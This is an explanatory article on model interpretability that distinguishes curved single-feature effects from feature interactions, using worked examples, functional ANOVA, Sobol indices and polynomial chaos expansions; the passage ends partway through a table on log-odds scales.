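# Curved effects of single features and interactions between features: which drives a model's predictions, and how to tell

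## What is the difference between a curved effect and an interaction?

A predictive model in machine learning is a function that takes the values of several features (input variables, such as a person's age and income) and returns a number, such as a price or a probability. In a linear model, that number is a weighted sum of the features, so one more unit of a feature changes the output by the same amount regardless of that feature's starting value or the values of the other features. Most modern models depart from this rule, and they can do so in two ways. A feature's effect can be curved, so that the tenth unit changes the output by more or less than the first. Or the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another, which is called an interaction. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) trace the nonlinearity of machine-learning models to these two sources and criticize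 the usual explanation methods for concentrating on curves and often overlooking interactions.

*GLM, GAM and more*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, uses bike rental data in which temperature has both a curved effect and an interaction. The effect is curved because an extra degree increases rentals at 10 °C but reduces them at 30 °C. Temperature also interacts with the type of day, since it matters less on workdays, when people cycle to work whatever the weather. When Molnar adds a column for workday times temperature to a linear model, the model predicts 74.5 more rentals per degree on days off and 40.1 on workdays. Transforming the temperature column or replacing its straight line with a smooth function can capture the curve, but the interaction requires a term that contains both features.

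### Degree, order and a confusing phrase

Polynomial terms show the difference most clearly. The degree of a term is the sum of its exponents. Its order here means the number of different features in it. So x² has degree 2 and order 1, x·z has degree 2 and order 2, and x²·z has degree 3 and order 2.

Software often produces curved terms and interactions together. Given two features a and b and a maximum degree of 2, *PolynomialFeatures* in the Python library scikit-learn generates the columns 1, a, b, a², ab and b². Its "interaction_only" option drops the squares because it excludes every term that raises a feature to a power of two or more. In a degree-3 expansion, it would also drop a²b, even though a²b is as much an interaction as ab.

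The phrase "higher-order" is even more ambiguous. Minitab's *Which terms should I fit in a response surface design?*, a help page for a statistics package, counts both squares and interactions as second-order terms, so "order" there means degree. *Response surface designs*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise uses "third-order" for a cubic model, which contains both x1³ and x1·x2·x3. But elsewhere in the handbook, NIST writes of "higher-order terms or interactions", as if the two were alternatives. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021), a higher-order interaction is one among more than two features. A report that "higher-order effects" drive a model could therefore mean curved effects, interactions or both.

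The number of pairwise products also grows faster than the number of squares as features are added. NIST counts 15 terms in a full quadratic model with four features: a constant, four linear terms, six products and four squares. With 50 features, there are 50 squares and 1,225 products.

### Main effects, additive models and interactions

A main effect is the part of a model's output that depends on one feature alone, and it can be straight or curved. An additive model is a constant plus main effects. An interaction is the part of the output that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce.

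In *Feature Interaction*, another chapter of Molnar's book, a model values a small house in a bad location at 150,000. A good location adds 50,000 and a big house adds 100,000, so a big house in a good location comes to 300,000. This model is additive. If that last price were 400,000 and the other three stayed the same, size would be worth 100,000 in the bad location and 200,000 in the good one. Separate adjustments for size and location could not produce all four prices, and the extra 100,000 for a big house in a good location would be the interaction.

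A house that is either small or big cannot show a curve, because a straight line fits any two points. It takes at least three values. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give an example with three values of x1 and two of x2:

| | Additive: x2 = 0 | Additive: x2 = 1 | Interaction: x2 = 0 | Interaction: x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
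| x1 = 3 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 130 |

In the additive columns, moving x1 from 1 to 2 lowers the output by 10 and moving it from 2 to 3 lowers it by 20, so the effect of x1 is curved. But x2 adds 20 in every row, so there is no interaction. Changing one cell from 90 to 130 creates an interaction, because x2 then adds 60 in the last row.

Two features can interact without being multiplied together. Under the general definition that Tsang and colleagues use, two features interact if the function cannot be written as g(x1) + h(x2) for any g and h. By this definition, sin(x1 + x2) contains an interaction, although it looks like a single curve, because it applies the curve to the sum of the features rather than adding a separate curve for each.

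For smooth functions, derivatives can help distinguish a curved effect from an interaction. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (Najafi, Luo and Liu, 2025) measures a feature's own nonlinearity by differentiating the model twice with respect to that feature, and its interaction with another feature by differentiating once with respect to each. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the model is additive in that pair. But a nonzero second derivative with respect to one feature can come from an interaction rather than a curved main effect. For example, the second derivative of x1²·x2 with respect to x1 is 2·x2, which is rarely zero, yet the term has no main effect of x1 if x2 averages zero independently of x1.

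### Three parts, not two

A model's behaviour has three parts to tell apart: straight main effects, curved main effects and interactions. Sorting it into only "linear" and "interactions" leaves out the curved main effects, which are what remains of each main effect after subtracting its best-fitting straight line.

A power term can be partly straight. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best straight-line fit to x³ is then 3x, which accounts for 9 of the 15 units of variance in x³, so three fifths of this "cubic effect" is straight. The best straight-line fit to x² is flat, so the whole effect is curved.

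A model without interactions doesn't have to contain curves, because a plain weighted sum is also an additive model. In tutorial slides, Caruana (2020) orders models by how much they allow: linear, additive, additive with interaction terms, and unrestricted. Going from linear to additive allows curves, and the next step allows interactions. If an unrestricted model beats a linear one, the gap could come from either, and only an additive model without interaction terms can help separate them. A model can also include interactions without curves. Minitab's menu offers "linear and squares" and "linear and 2-way interactions" as separate choices.

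### Three small models

A pair of artificial models makes the problem sharp. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features, and define

- the curve model, C = x1² + x2²
- the product model, P = 2·x1·x2
- their sum, T = C + P = (x1 + x2)²

C is additive and, apart from its constant average of 2, consists entirely of curves. P has no main effects, since its average over x2 is zero at any fixed value of x1. A product of features whose averages are not zero would also contain main effects, which a formal decomposition separates out. None of the three models has a straight part, so a linear regression with unlimited data would fit a flat plane to each.

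The curves and the interaction each contribute half of T's variance. Each square has variance 2, so C has variance 4. P has mean zero and its square averages 4, so its variance is also 4. C and P are uncorrelated, because C·P = 2·x1³·x2 + 2·x1·x2³ and both terms average zero. T therefore has variance 4 + 4 = 8.

The models still behave quite differently. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, C and P both equal 2. Changing x2 to −1 leaves C at 2 but lowers P to −2. If x2 is held at zero while x1 varies, C traces a parabola and P stays constant. T traces the same parabola as C, so an analyst who varied only x1 while x2 was zero would miss the interaction in T.

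### Attributions, baselines, rankings and ablations

An attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to a single prediction or to a model's predictions in general. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders of adding the features. Because SHAP gives one number per feature, it has no separate score for an interaction, whose contribution is included in the scores of the features involved. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tried to measure how much information this loses. He sorted features by whether they act alone or whether other features amplify, replace, switch off or reverse them. On real datasets, the two features fell into different categories in 45–57% of pairs with nearly identical SHAP values. The exact share depends on his cutoffs for what counts as a relevant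 effect, but it seems unlikely that any cutoff would eliminate the problem.

A baseline is the set of input values that stands for "feature absent". Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe it as a neutral reference that conveys an absence of signal. A blank space can serve this purpose in a sentence, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally. In C, setting x1 to 1 raises the output by 1 from a baseline of 0 and lowers it by 3 from a baseline of 2. Some methods instead average over a reference distribution, such as the training data. This is still a choice, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from their survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions. According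 to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from its baseline. A single baseline also gives only two values per feature, the actual one and the reference, which are too few to reveal a curve.

A feature ranking sorts features by an overall importance score. One common method averages the absolute Shapley values of each feature over all observations. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) uses this method. Another, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the prediction error grows, as *midr* (2025) explains. Both methods tie x1 and x2 in C and in P, as would any score that treats features alike, because swapping the two features leaves each formula unchanged and both features have the same distribution. The ranking is therefore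 the same for a model made only of curves and a model made only of interaction.

An ablation removes, shuffles or fixes something to see how the output or the accuracy changes. Researchers studying the insides of neural networks often set a component to zero or to its average value, the two standard options in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Inputs can be ablated too. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) replaces each feature with its mean and measures the change in output. Doing this to x1 leaves x2² in C but reduces P to zero, because x2 affects P only through x1. Leave-one-covariate-out, which *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) builds on, takes more computation because it retrains the model without the feature and then compares predictive performance. Retraining lets the model compensate for the missing feature with the remaining ones, so it measures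 something different from editing the input of a finished model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes a related distinction between a feature's predictiveness and the output's sensitivity to it.

### Why the difference matters

Auditors usually want to know for whom a feature matters, and overlooking an interaction can mislead them about this. In a medical-insurance model that Oh examined, smoking has a large effect on its own, plus an interaction with body-mass index that changes sign at an index of 30. The model therefore adds more for smoking on one side of 30 than on the other. A curved effect of body-mass index alone could not produce this difference, because it would shift the predictions for smokers and non-smokers with the same index by the same amount.

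Simplifying a model by replacing it with an additive one loses nothing for C, half the variance for T, and all of it for P. Insurers face a similar question when they add a few interactions to an otherwise additive tariff, but they also have to consider that an interaction may be noise. Gao and Sun trained two models on separate parts of a French motor-insurance dataset. The second model reproduced 78% of the pattern of the first model's strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the pattern of its fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region.

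Importance scores can mislead here too. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a model with four yes-or-no features and six columns for their pairwise interactions. The interaction columns took 61.7% of the importance in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), yet models with all ten columns averaged 59.5% accuracy, against 59.7% with the original four. The paper's explanation, that the extra columns mostly repeat what the main effects already capture, seems right but incomplete, because a random forest can also build interactions out of the four original columns. The result is therefore good evidence that one can drop the extra columns, but much weaker evidence that interactions do not matter.

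Curves and interactions cause extrapolation errors in different places. If house prices are additive, three of the four prices determine the last one, so a modeller who has never seen a big house in a good location can still value it at 300,000. With the interaction, that estimate is 100,000 too low. A curved main effect doesn't cause this problem for new combinations of familiar values, but it becomes risky when a feature leaves the range the model has seen. Wherever x1 equals x2, C and P both reduce to 2·x1², so a modeller with data from that line alone could not tell them apart. But at x1 = 3 and x2 = −3, C predicts 18 and P predicts −18.

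## How can a model be split into single-feature and joint parts?

Functional decomposition writes a model as the sum of a constant, a function of each single feature, a function of each pair of features, and so on up to one function of all the features together. Statisticians also call it functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance, because under the right conditions it splits the variance of the output as well as the output itself. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace the version for independent features to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The version for dependent features is much more recent and still partly unfinished.

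### The recipe for independent features

In *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016) build the parts in order, starting with those that involve the fewest features. Here E[·] is an average over the reference distribution, and E[· | x1] is the same average with x1 held at a given value.

1. The constant is the average output: f0 = E[f].
2. The main effect of x1 is the average output at a given x1, minus the constant: f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f0.
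3. The interaction of x1 and x2 is the average output at a given pair of values, minus everything found so far: f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − f0.

Sets of three or more features follow the same pattern. The features can have any distributions as long as they are independent, as *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) points out.

An interaction is therefore a remainder. Nothing in the recipe looks for products, and the interaction is whatever is left once the main effects have absorbed all they can. The four house prices with an interaction show the arithmetic. Suppose that the four kinds of house are equally common. In thousands:

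| House | Price | Constant | Size | Location | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, bad location | 150 | 250 | −75 | −50 | +25 |
| Small, good location | 200 | 250 | −75 | +50 | −25 |
| Big, bad location | 250 | 250 | +75 | −50 | −25 |
| Big, good location | 400 | 250 | +75 | +50 | +25 |

The extra 100,000 for a big house in a good location is no longer assigned to one row. Size adds 100,000 in a bad location and 200,000 in a good one, so its main effect is the average, 150,000. The interaction is only the departure from such averages, which is 25,000 up or down in every row.

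### Why the variances add

Each part averages to zero over any one of its own features. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) uses this property to define the parts. In the table, the interaction for big houses is −25 in a bad location and +25 in a good one, so it averages to zero over location.

Of any two different parts, at least one contains a feature that the other lacks. When the product of the two parts is averaged over that feature, with all the others held fixed, the part without the feature stays constant and the part with it averages to zero. The product therefore averages to zero over all the features too. This means the two parts are uncorrelated, and the variance of the model is the sum of the variances of its parts. Independence is needed only so that holding the other features fixed does not change the distribution of the feature being averaged over.

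In the house example, prices have a variance of 8,750, of which size accounts for 5,625, location for 2,500 and the interaction for 625. The interaction's share is only 7%, even though a good location doubles what size is worth, because most of the effect of the extra 100,000 on prices is counted as a higher average value of size and of location.

The model T = (x1 + x2)², with independent standard normal features, takes only a few lines. Its average is 2. Written out, T is x1² + 2·x1·x2 + x2². Averaging over x2 at a fixed x1 removes the middle term and turns the last one into 1, which leaves x1² + 1. Subtracting the constant gives the main effect x1² − 1, and x2 has the main effect x2² − 1 by the same steps. What remains is

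T − 2 − (x1² − 1) − (x2² − 1) = 2·x1·x2.

The constant and the two main effects add up to the curve model C, and the remainder is the product model P. C and P each have a variance of 4, half of T's 8. The calculation used only averages of T's output, so it would also work for a model whose formula is unknown.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices turn these variances into shares. The first-order index of a feature is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of the output. The total index adds up the shares of every part that contains the feature, including all its interactions. For x1:

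| Model | Main effect of x1 | Interaction | All variance | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The values for x2 are the same, so ranking by either index still gives a tie. But using both indices distinguishes the three models.

The first-order index also measures the share of uncertainty about the output that learning a feature's value would remove, on average. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) base their estimator on this interpretation in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*. In P, learning x1 leaves a variance of 4·x1², which averages 4, the same as P's original variance. Learning x1 therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty on average, although it can help a great deal in a particular case (if x1 is zero, so is the output).

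The gap between a feature's first-order and total indices is the share of variance that it contributes jointly with other features. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), a feature whose two indices are close has no interactions, and a large gap indicates strong ones. Finding out which features interact requires an index for each pair, such as the variance of f12 divided by the variance of the output. Adding up the gaps of several features counts interactions more than once, because an interaction between two features is included in both their total indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) gives this as the reason why total indices need not sum to one, and in T they sum to 1.5. The overall share of interactions is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices, or 0.5 for T.

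*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap a second meaning. It distinguishes a feature's pure effect, which leaves out its interactions, from its full effect, which includes all of them. In its example, a model contains the term 3·x1·x2, and x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x1 is zero everywhere and its full effect is 3·x1·x2, so two defensible explanations of the same prediction disagree completely. For independent features, the paper proves that the average squared disagreement, summed over the features, equals the sum of the gaps measured in units of variance. T fits this result, because the two explanations of x1 differ by 2·x1·x2, which has a mean square of 4, and half of 8 is 4.

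Sobol indices don't distinguish straight main effects from curved ones. The plain sum x1 + x2 has indices of 0.5 and 0.5 for each feature, the same as C, although its effects are all straight and C's are all curved.

Estimating these indices can also take many model runs. Le Gratiet and colleagues say that random sampling usually needs 1,000 to 10,000 runs per index. Portone and colleagues, who study models with more than 10,000 inputs, avoid extra runs by sorting existing samples into bins by the value of one input and measuring how much the output still varies within each bin. But they estimate only first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples. For P, even a perfect estimate of the first-order indices would be zero for both features, so an analyst who discarded every input with a small index would discard all of P's inputs.

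### The Ishigami function

Researchers who develop sensitivity methods often test them on the Ishigami function,

f = sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1,

with three independent features spread uniformly between −π and π. It's a good test because each feature behaves differently, and because the formula is misleading at first sight. The fourth power of x3 looks like the steepest curve in it. Yet *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) lists theoretical first-order indices of 0.3139 for x1, 0.4424 for x2 and exactly 0 for x3.

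The average output is the same for every x3 because, at a fixed x3, the last term of the formula is a constant times sin x1, which averages to zero. But x3 still affects individual outputs. Moving it from 0 to π raises the output by about 9.7 when x1 is π/2, lowers it by about 9.7 when x1 is −π/2, and leaves it unchanged when x1 is 0.

The last term is not a pure interaction either. Averaged over x3, x3⁴ equals π⁴/5, or about 19.5, so the term contributes 1.95·sin x1 to the main effect of x1. Only the departure of x3⁴ from its average belongs to the interaction. With the variance formulas that Portone and colleagues give, the full split is:

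| Part | Function | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 2.95·sin x1 | 4.35 | 0.31 |
| Main effect of x2 | 7·sin² x2 − 3.5 | 6.13 | 0.44 |
| Interaction of x1 and x3 | 0.1·(x3⁴ − π⁴/5)·sin x1 | 3.37 | 0.24 |

The total indices are therefore 0.56 for x1, 0.44 for x2 and 0.24 for x3. All of x2's influence comes from a curve. Its two indices are equal, so it has no interactions, and its main effect is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. x3 acts only through an interaction. A ranking by total index would place x2 above x3 without showing this difference.

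### One table for straight, curved and joint variance

To separate straight from curved main effects, one can write the model in polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under the reference distribution. Engineers call this a polynomial chaos expansion, although it has nothing to do with chaos theory. Le Gratiet and colleagues list the right family for each common distribution: Hermite polynomials for normal features, Legendre polynomials for uniform ones. For a standard normal feature, the first three after the constant are

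x, (x² − 1)/√2 and (x³ − 3x)/√6.

Each polynomial has mean 0 and variance 1. The first is a straight line, and the others are what remains of x² and x³ after subtracting the part that lower powers can fit. The cubic x³ is 3 times the first polynomial plus √6 times the third, so the straight line accounts for three-fifths of its variance, as before.

For several features, one multiplies the single-feature polynomials together and labels each product with its degree in each feature. A product labeled (2, 0) has degree 2 in x1 and doesn't involve x2, so it belongs to a curved main effect of x1, while a product labeled (1, 1) belongs to an interaction. Because the products are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, each contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. Adding the squares for the relevant products gives the Sobol indices.

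Portone and colleagues use a test function that has one term of each kind, x1 + x2² + x1·x2. With standard normal features, its variance of 4 falls into the following places:

| | Degree 0 in x2 | Degree 1 in x2 | Degree 2 in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Degree 0 in x1** | (constant) | 0 | 2 |
| **Degree 1 in x1** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Degree 2 in x1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis in Epidemic Modelling using Polynomial Chaos* (2021) arranges coefficients in the same kind of grid. The top row and left column hold the main effects, which are straight at degree 1 and curved at higher degrees. The interior holds the interactions. This function is a quarter straight, half curved and a quarter joint. T would have 2 at each of the curved positions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 4 at (1, 1).

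The grid also helps prevent misreadings of a formula. The term x1²·x2 contains a main effect of x2 as well as an interaction, because it equals x2 + (x1² − 1)·x2. Of its variance of 3, the straight main effect of x2 accounts for 1 and the interaction for 2.

The method also splits the main effect of x1 in the Ishigami function into straight and curved parts. The best straight line through sin x1 on this interval captures 6/π², or 61%, of its variance. The function's variance is therefore about 19% straight, 57% curved and 24% joint. Published Sobol indices don't show this split because they give a single value, 0.31, for the main effect of x1.

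Such a table depends on both the model and the reference distribution. If the coefficient of the product in the test function is raised from 1 to 10, the formulas of Portone and colleagues show that the interaction accounts for 97% of the variance for standard normal features but only 10% for features spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Uniform features on that interval average one half, so most of the variance of 10·x1·x2 comes from the linear main effects 5·x1 and 5·x2.

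For most real models the expansion is infinite, so analysts cut it off at a maximum degree, typically 3 to 5 according to Le Gratiet and colleagues. The number of coefficients still grows fast, reaching 15,504 for 15 features and a maximum degree of 5. Sparse fitting methods keep only the coefficients that matter, which in practice are often few. Le Gratiet and colleagues fitted sparse expansions to the Ishigami function 100 times at each of several sample sizes. The estimated first-order indices were already good with 60 runs of the function and almost perfect with 100 runs. *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2025) presents a more recent, learned version that still has exact formulas for the variance and both kinds of Sobol index.

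These exact formulas apply to the fitted expansion, and Le Gratiet and colleagues warn that the indices are relevant to the original model only if the expansion predicts it accurately. An expansion that misses 20% of the variance could be missing only interactions, in which case its indices would be precise but would misidentify which kind of effect dominates.

### When the features depend on each other

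Real features are rarely independent, and without independence the recipe fails even on simple models. Suppose the model is x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. At a given x1, the average of x2 is 0.5·x1, so the average output is 1.5·x1. The recipe would therefore give main effects of 1.5·x1 and 1.5·x2. These add up to 1.5·(x1 + x2), so the recipe would count the remaining −0.5·(x1 + x2) as an interaction, even though the model has none.

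One way around this is to average over the other features as if they were independent of x1. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, call the result the marginal decomposition, as opposed to the conditional one above. For the plain sum, it correctly returns x1, x2 and no interaction. It also assigns no effect to a feature that the model ignores. Langbein and colleagues prove that the conditional decomposition can credit such a feature because it is correlated with one that the model uses. But the marginal decomposition averages over combinations of values that may hardly ever occur. Each decomposition is unique once the analyst has fixed the reference distribution, but they serve different purposes, and Langbein and colleagues describe the marginal one as true to the model and the conditional one as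 true to the data.

A third approach keeps the real distribution and changes the rule that defines the parts. Stone introduced it in the 1990s, and Hooker developed it for dependent features in 2007. The rule, hierarchical orthogonality, requires each part to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, the interaction of x1 and x2 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone. Two main effects may still be correlated with each other.

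For the plain sum, this again gives main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction. The sum has a variance of 3, but the two main effects have a variance of only 1 each. The remaining 1 is twice their covariance of 0.5. It comes from both features but is not an interaction, so the variance no longer divides into separate shares for main effects and interactions. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) likewise notes that the parts stop being orthogonal when inputs are correlated. Correlation also makes products overlap with squares, so part of a product counts as a main effect.

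### An explicit basis for dependent features

For a long time, the rule set conditions on the parts but gave no formula for them. Ferrere and colleagues have now found one, first for categorical features and then for continuous ones. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) solves the categorical case with building blocks that are plus and minus signs divided by probabilities. For the houses, the block for the interaction of size and location has the signs +, −, −, + from the table above, each divided by the probability of that kind of house. Averaging over the houses multiplies each entry by that same probability, so the probabilities cancel and the signs add up to zero, however unequal the four probabilities are. If they are equal, as in the table, the block is just the signs, up to a common factor.

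The method is exact for any pattern of dependence. It solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per combination of categories, which is practical up to roughly 10,000 combinations, or 13 yes-or-no features. The decomposition is unique only if every combination occurs with some probability. If the market had no big houses in good locations, an additive formula would fit the three remaining prices exactly, but so would many formulas with an interaction. Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest decomposition in such cases. This is sensible, but the absence of an interaction then results from their preference and is not a finding about the model.

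For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues replace the signs with Legendre polynomials and the probabilities with densities. A building block for the pair x1 and x2 is, apart from a scaling factor,

(Legendre polynomial in x1) × (Legendre polynomial in x2) ÷ (joint density of x1 and x2).

We can check the rule by multiplying this block by any function of x1 alone and averaging. The density in the average cancels the density in the denominator, leaving an ordinary integral over x2 of a Legendre polynomial of degree 1 or more, which is zero. The proof for larger sets works the same way. Every model with finite variance has exactly one set of coefficients on these blocks, and a small change in the model changes the coefficients only a little. If the features are independent, the result is the classical decomposition.

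Each block is still labeled with its features and its degree in each, so the blocks separate main effects from interactions as cleanly as before. They separate straight effects from curved ones less cleanly, because the lowest block for a single feature is x divided by the feature's density, which is a straight line only if the feature is uniformly distributed. The squared coefficients also no longer equal variances, since the blocks can overlap. To get the curved part of a main effect, an analyst would have to compute the whole main effect and then subtract its best-fitting line.

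The theorem assumes that the features fill a bounded box and that their joint density stays between two positive limits everywhere in it, so no combination of values inside the box can be impossible or nearly so. A dataset with both x and x² as columns breaks this assumption because the pair always lies on a parabola. Columns tied by accounting identities would break it too.

Computing the decomposition from data is the weakest part so far. Ferrere and colleagues truncate the expansion, estimate the densities from the sample and fit the coefficients by least squares. With eight features, pairs of features and a maximum degree of 10 in each, this requires 2,881 coefficients, 2,800 of them for pairs. They tested the procedure on an artificial model with known parts and three features, one of them irrelevant, and it recovered the main effects. But the pairwise correlations were only about 0.17,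 so this was a mild test of a method meant for dependent features. On real datasets, main effects and pairs reproduced most of the variance in the trained models' predictions.

They name the lack of a statistical theory as the main limitation of their work. Nobody has yet worked out how fast the estimates converge to the true values, or how errors in the estimated densities combine with the error from truncating the expansion. An analyst who finds that an interaction accounts for 3% of the variance therefore has no theoretical standard error for that figure, and can do little more than repeat the estimate on fresh data and check whether it is still about 3%.

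## When does the answer depend on how the model is described?

An analyst who reports that interactions account for 3% of a model's variance has chosen a baseline or reference distribution, a scale for the output, coordinates for the inputs, and which inputs to treat as a single feature. Even with unlimited data, changing any of these choices can turn an interaction into a main effect, or the reverse, without changing any of the model's predictions.

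### Baseline and centering

Suppose a model returns the product x1·x2, where the features are independent with mean 3 and variance 1. If z1 and z2 are the departures from the mean, then

x1·x2 = (3 + z1)·(3 + z2) = 9 + 3·z1 + 3·z2 + z1·z2.

The two main effects each have a variance of 9, and the interaction has a variance of 1. Straight main effects therefore account for 18/19 of the variance, or about 95%, even though the formula is only a product. If the features had mean 0, the interaction would account for all the variance.

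Regression coefficients are a worse guide than the variance split, because they depend on where each column's zero is set. A regression on the raw columns gives coefficients of 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for their product. If the analyst first subtracts 3 from each column, the coefficients become 3, 3 and 1. The two fits make identical predictions and have the same variance split, 18 to 1.

Changing a feature's mean can also shift variance share from an interaction to a curved effect. With standard normal features, the interaction accounts for two thirds of the variance of x1²·x2, and there is no curved main effect. If x2 has mean 3 instead, the curved main effect of x1 accounts for 86% of the variance and the interaction for only 10%.

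Using a fixed baseline instead of an average gives yet another split. For the product x1·x2 at x1 = 4 and x2 = 5, the prediction of 20 divides as follows:

| Reference | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 for both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Baseline of 3 for both | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Average over the data (mean 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that a baseline at the mean gives the same parts as averaging if the features are independent and no term raises a feature to a power. This is why the last two rows agree. With powers, the two methods no longer agree. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example that includes a multiple of x1·x2². This term is entirely an interaction from a baseline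 of zero, but averaging over standard normal features also gives x1 a main effect.

But neither a baseline nor an average over independent features can create an interaction in an additive model. This choice affects how large an interaction looks, but it doesn't change whether there is one.

### Purifying an interaction

Some models consist of separate main effects and interaction tables that an analyst can plot and read. But the parts that come out of the fitting software are not unique. For example,

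x1 + x2 + x1·x2 = (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 1,

so the same model can be two main effects plus a product, or a product alone. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that such equivalent forms can support contradictory interpretations. Their remedy, purification, moves everything that a main effect could explain out of the interaction. What remains is the interaction part of the functional decomposition.

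They also use logical operations as an example. AND returns 1 if both of two yes-or-no features are true, and OR returns 1 if at least one is. If all four combinations of the features are equally common, AND and OR have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign and account for a third of the variance in each. XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one feature is true, is entirely an interaction.

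The algorithm works on tables. It subtracts the average of each row from that row and adds it to the main effect of the corresponding feature, then does the same with the columns, and repeats until every row and column averages zero. No prediction changes, because whatever leaves the interaction goes into a main effect. The four houses show the steps, starting from a description in which the interaction is just the extra 100,000 for a big house in a good location (figures in thousands):

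| House | Interaction at first | After the rows (size) | After the columns (location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, bad location | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| Small, good location | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| Big, bad location | 0 | −50 | −25 |
| Big, good location | 100 | +50 | +25 |

One pass is enough here because the four kinds of house are equally common. With other weights, each pass at least halves the amount left to move. The weights also affect how much of the variance in prices the interaction accounts for. If 90% of houses were big and 90%, independently, were in good locations, it would account for 1.6% instead of 7%.

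Lengerich and colleagues found that purification noticeably changed fitted models. They trained boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Purification reversed the sign of many of the main effects. In a model of Californian house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artifact. Models generally changed less if their main effects were fitted before their interactions.

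Lengerich and colleagues also reinterpret a simulation by Wright, Ziegler and König, which had suggested that random forests are bad at finding interactions. The simulated datasets seemed to contain different kinds of interaction, but after purification nearly all had an interaction of the same strength. The main effects, however, were up to three times as strong in some datasets as in others. The forests had mainly recovered interactions between features with strong main effects, which is a more hopeful finding than the original one.

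### Output scale

The model exp(x1 + x2) has no interaction or curves on the log scale, where it is just x1 + x2. On the raw scale it is the product exp(x1)·exp(x2). If both features are independent and standard normal, and each factor is divided by its average, then each factor has mean 1 and variance e − 1, or 1.72. The two main effects then have a variance of 1.72 each, and the interaction has a variance of 1.72², or 2.95. The interaction therefore accounts for 46% of the total variance of 6.39. The straight-line parts of the main effects account for 31%, and their curved parts for 22%. The interaction's share is smaller when the features vary less, falling to 12% for a standard deviation of 0.5.

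Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose a small house costs 150,000 in a poor location and 200,000 in a good one, and a big house costs 250,000 in a poor location. If the big house costs 300,000 in a good location, size and location don't interact in money, because a good location adds 50,000 to the price of either house. If it costs about 333,000, they don't interact in logarithms, because a good location raises either price by a third. At 320,000, the interaction is positive in money and negative in logarithms.

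Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the output. In P = 2·x1·x2, for example, raising x1 raises P if x2 is positive and lowers it if x2 is negative. An increasing transformation preserves these directions. In an additive model, the direction of a feature's effect never depends on the other features, so no increasing transformation can make P additive.

Classifiers usually have two scales. Logistic regression adds up effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event, and then converts the total into a probability. Suppose each of two yes-or-no features adds 2 to the log-odds, with no interaction:

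| Log-odds with neither feature | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Added by the first | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10 points | 38 points |
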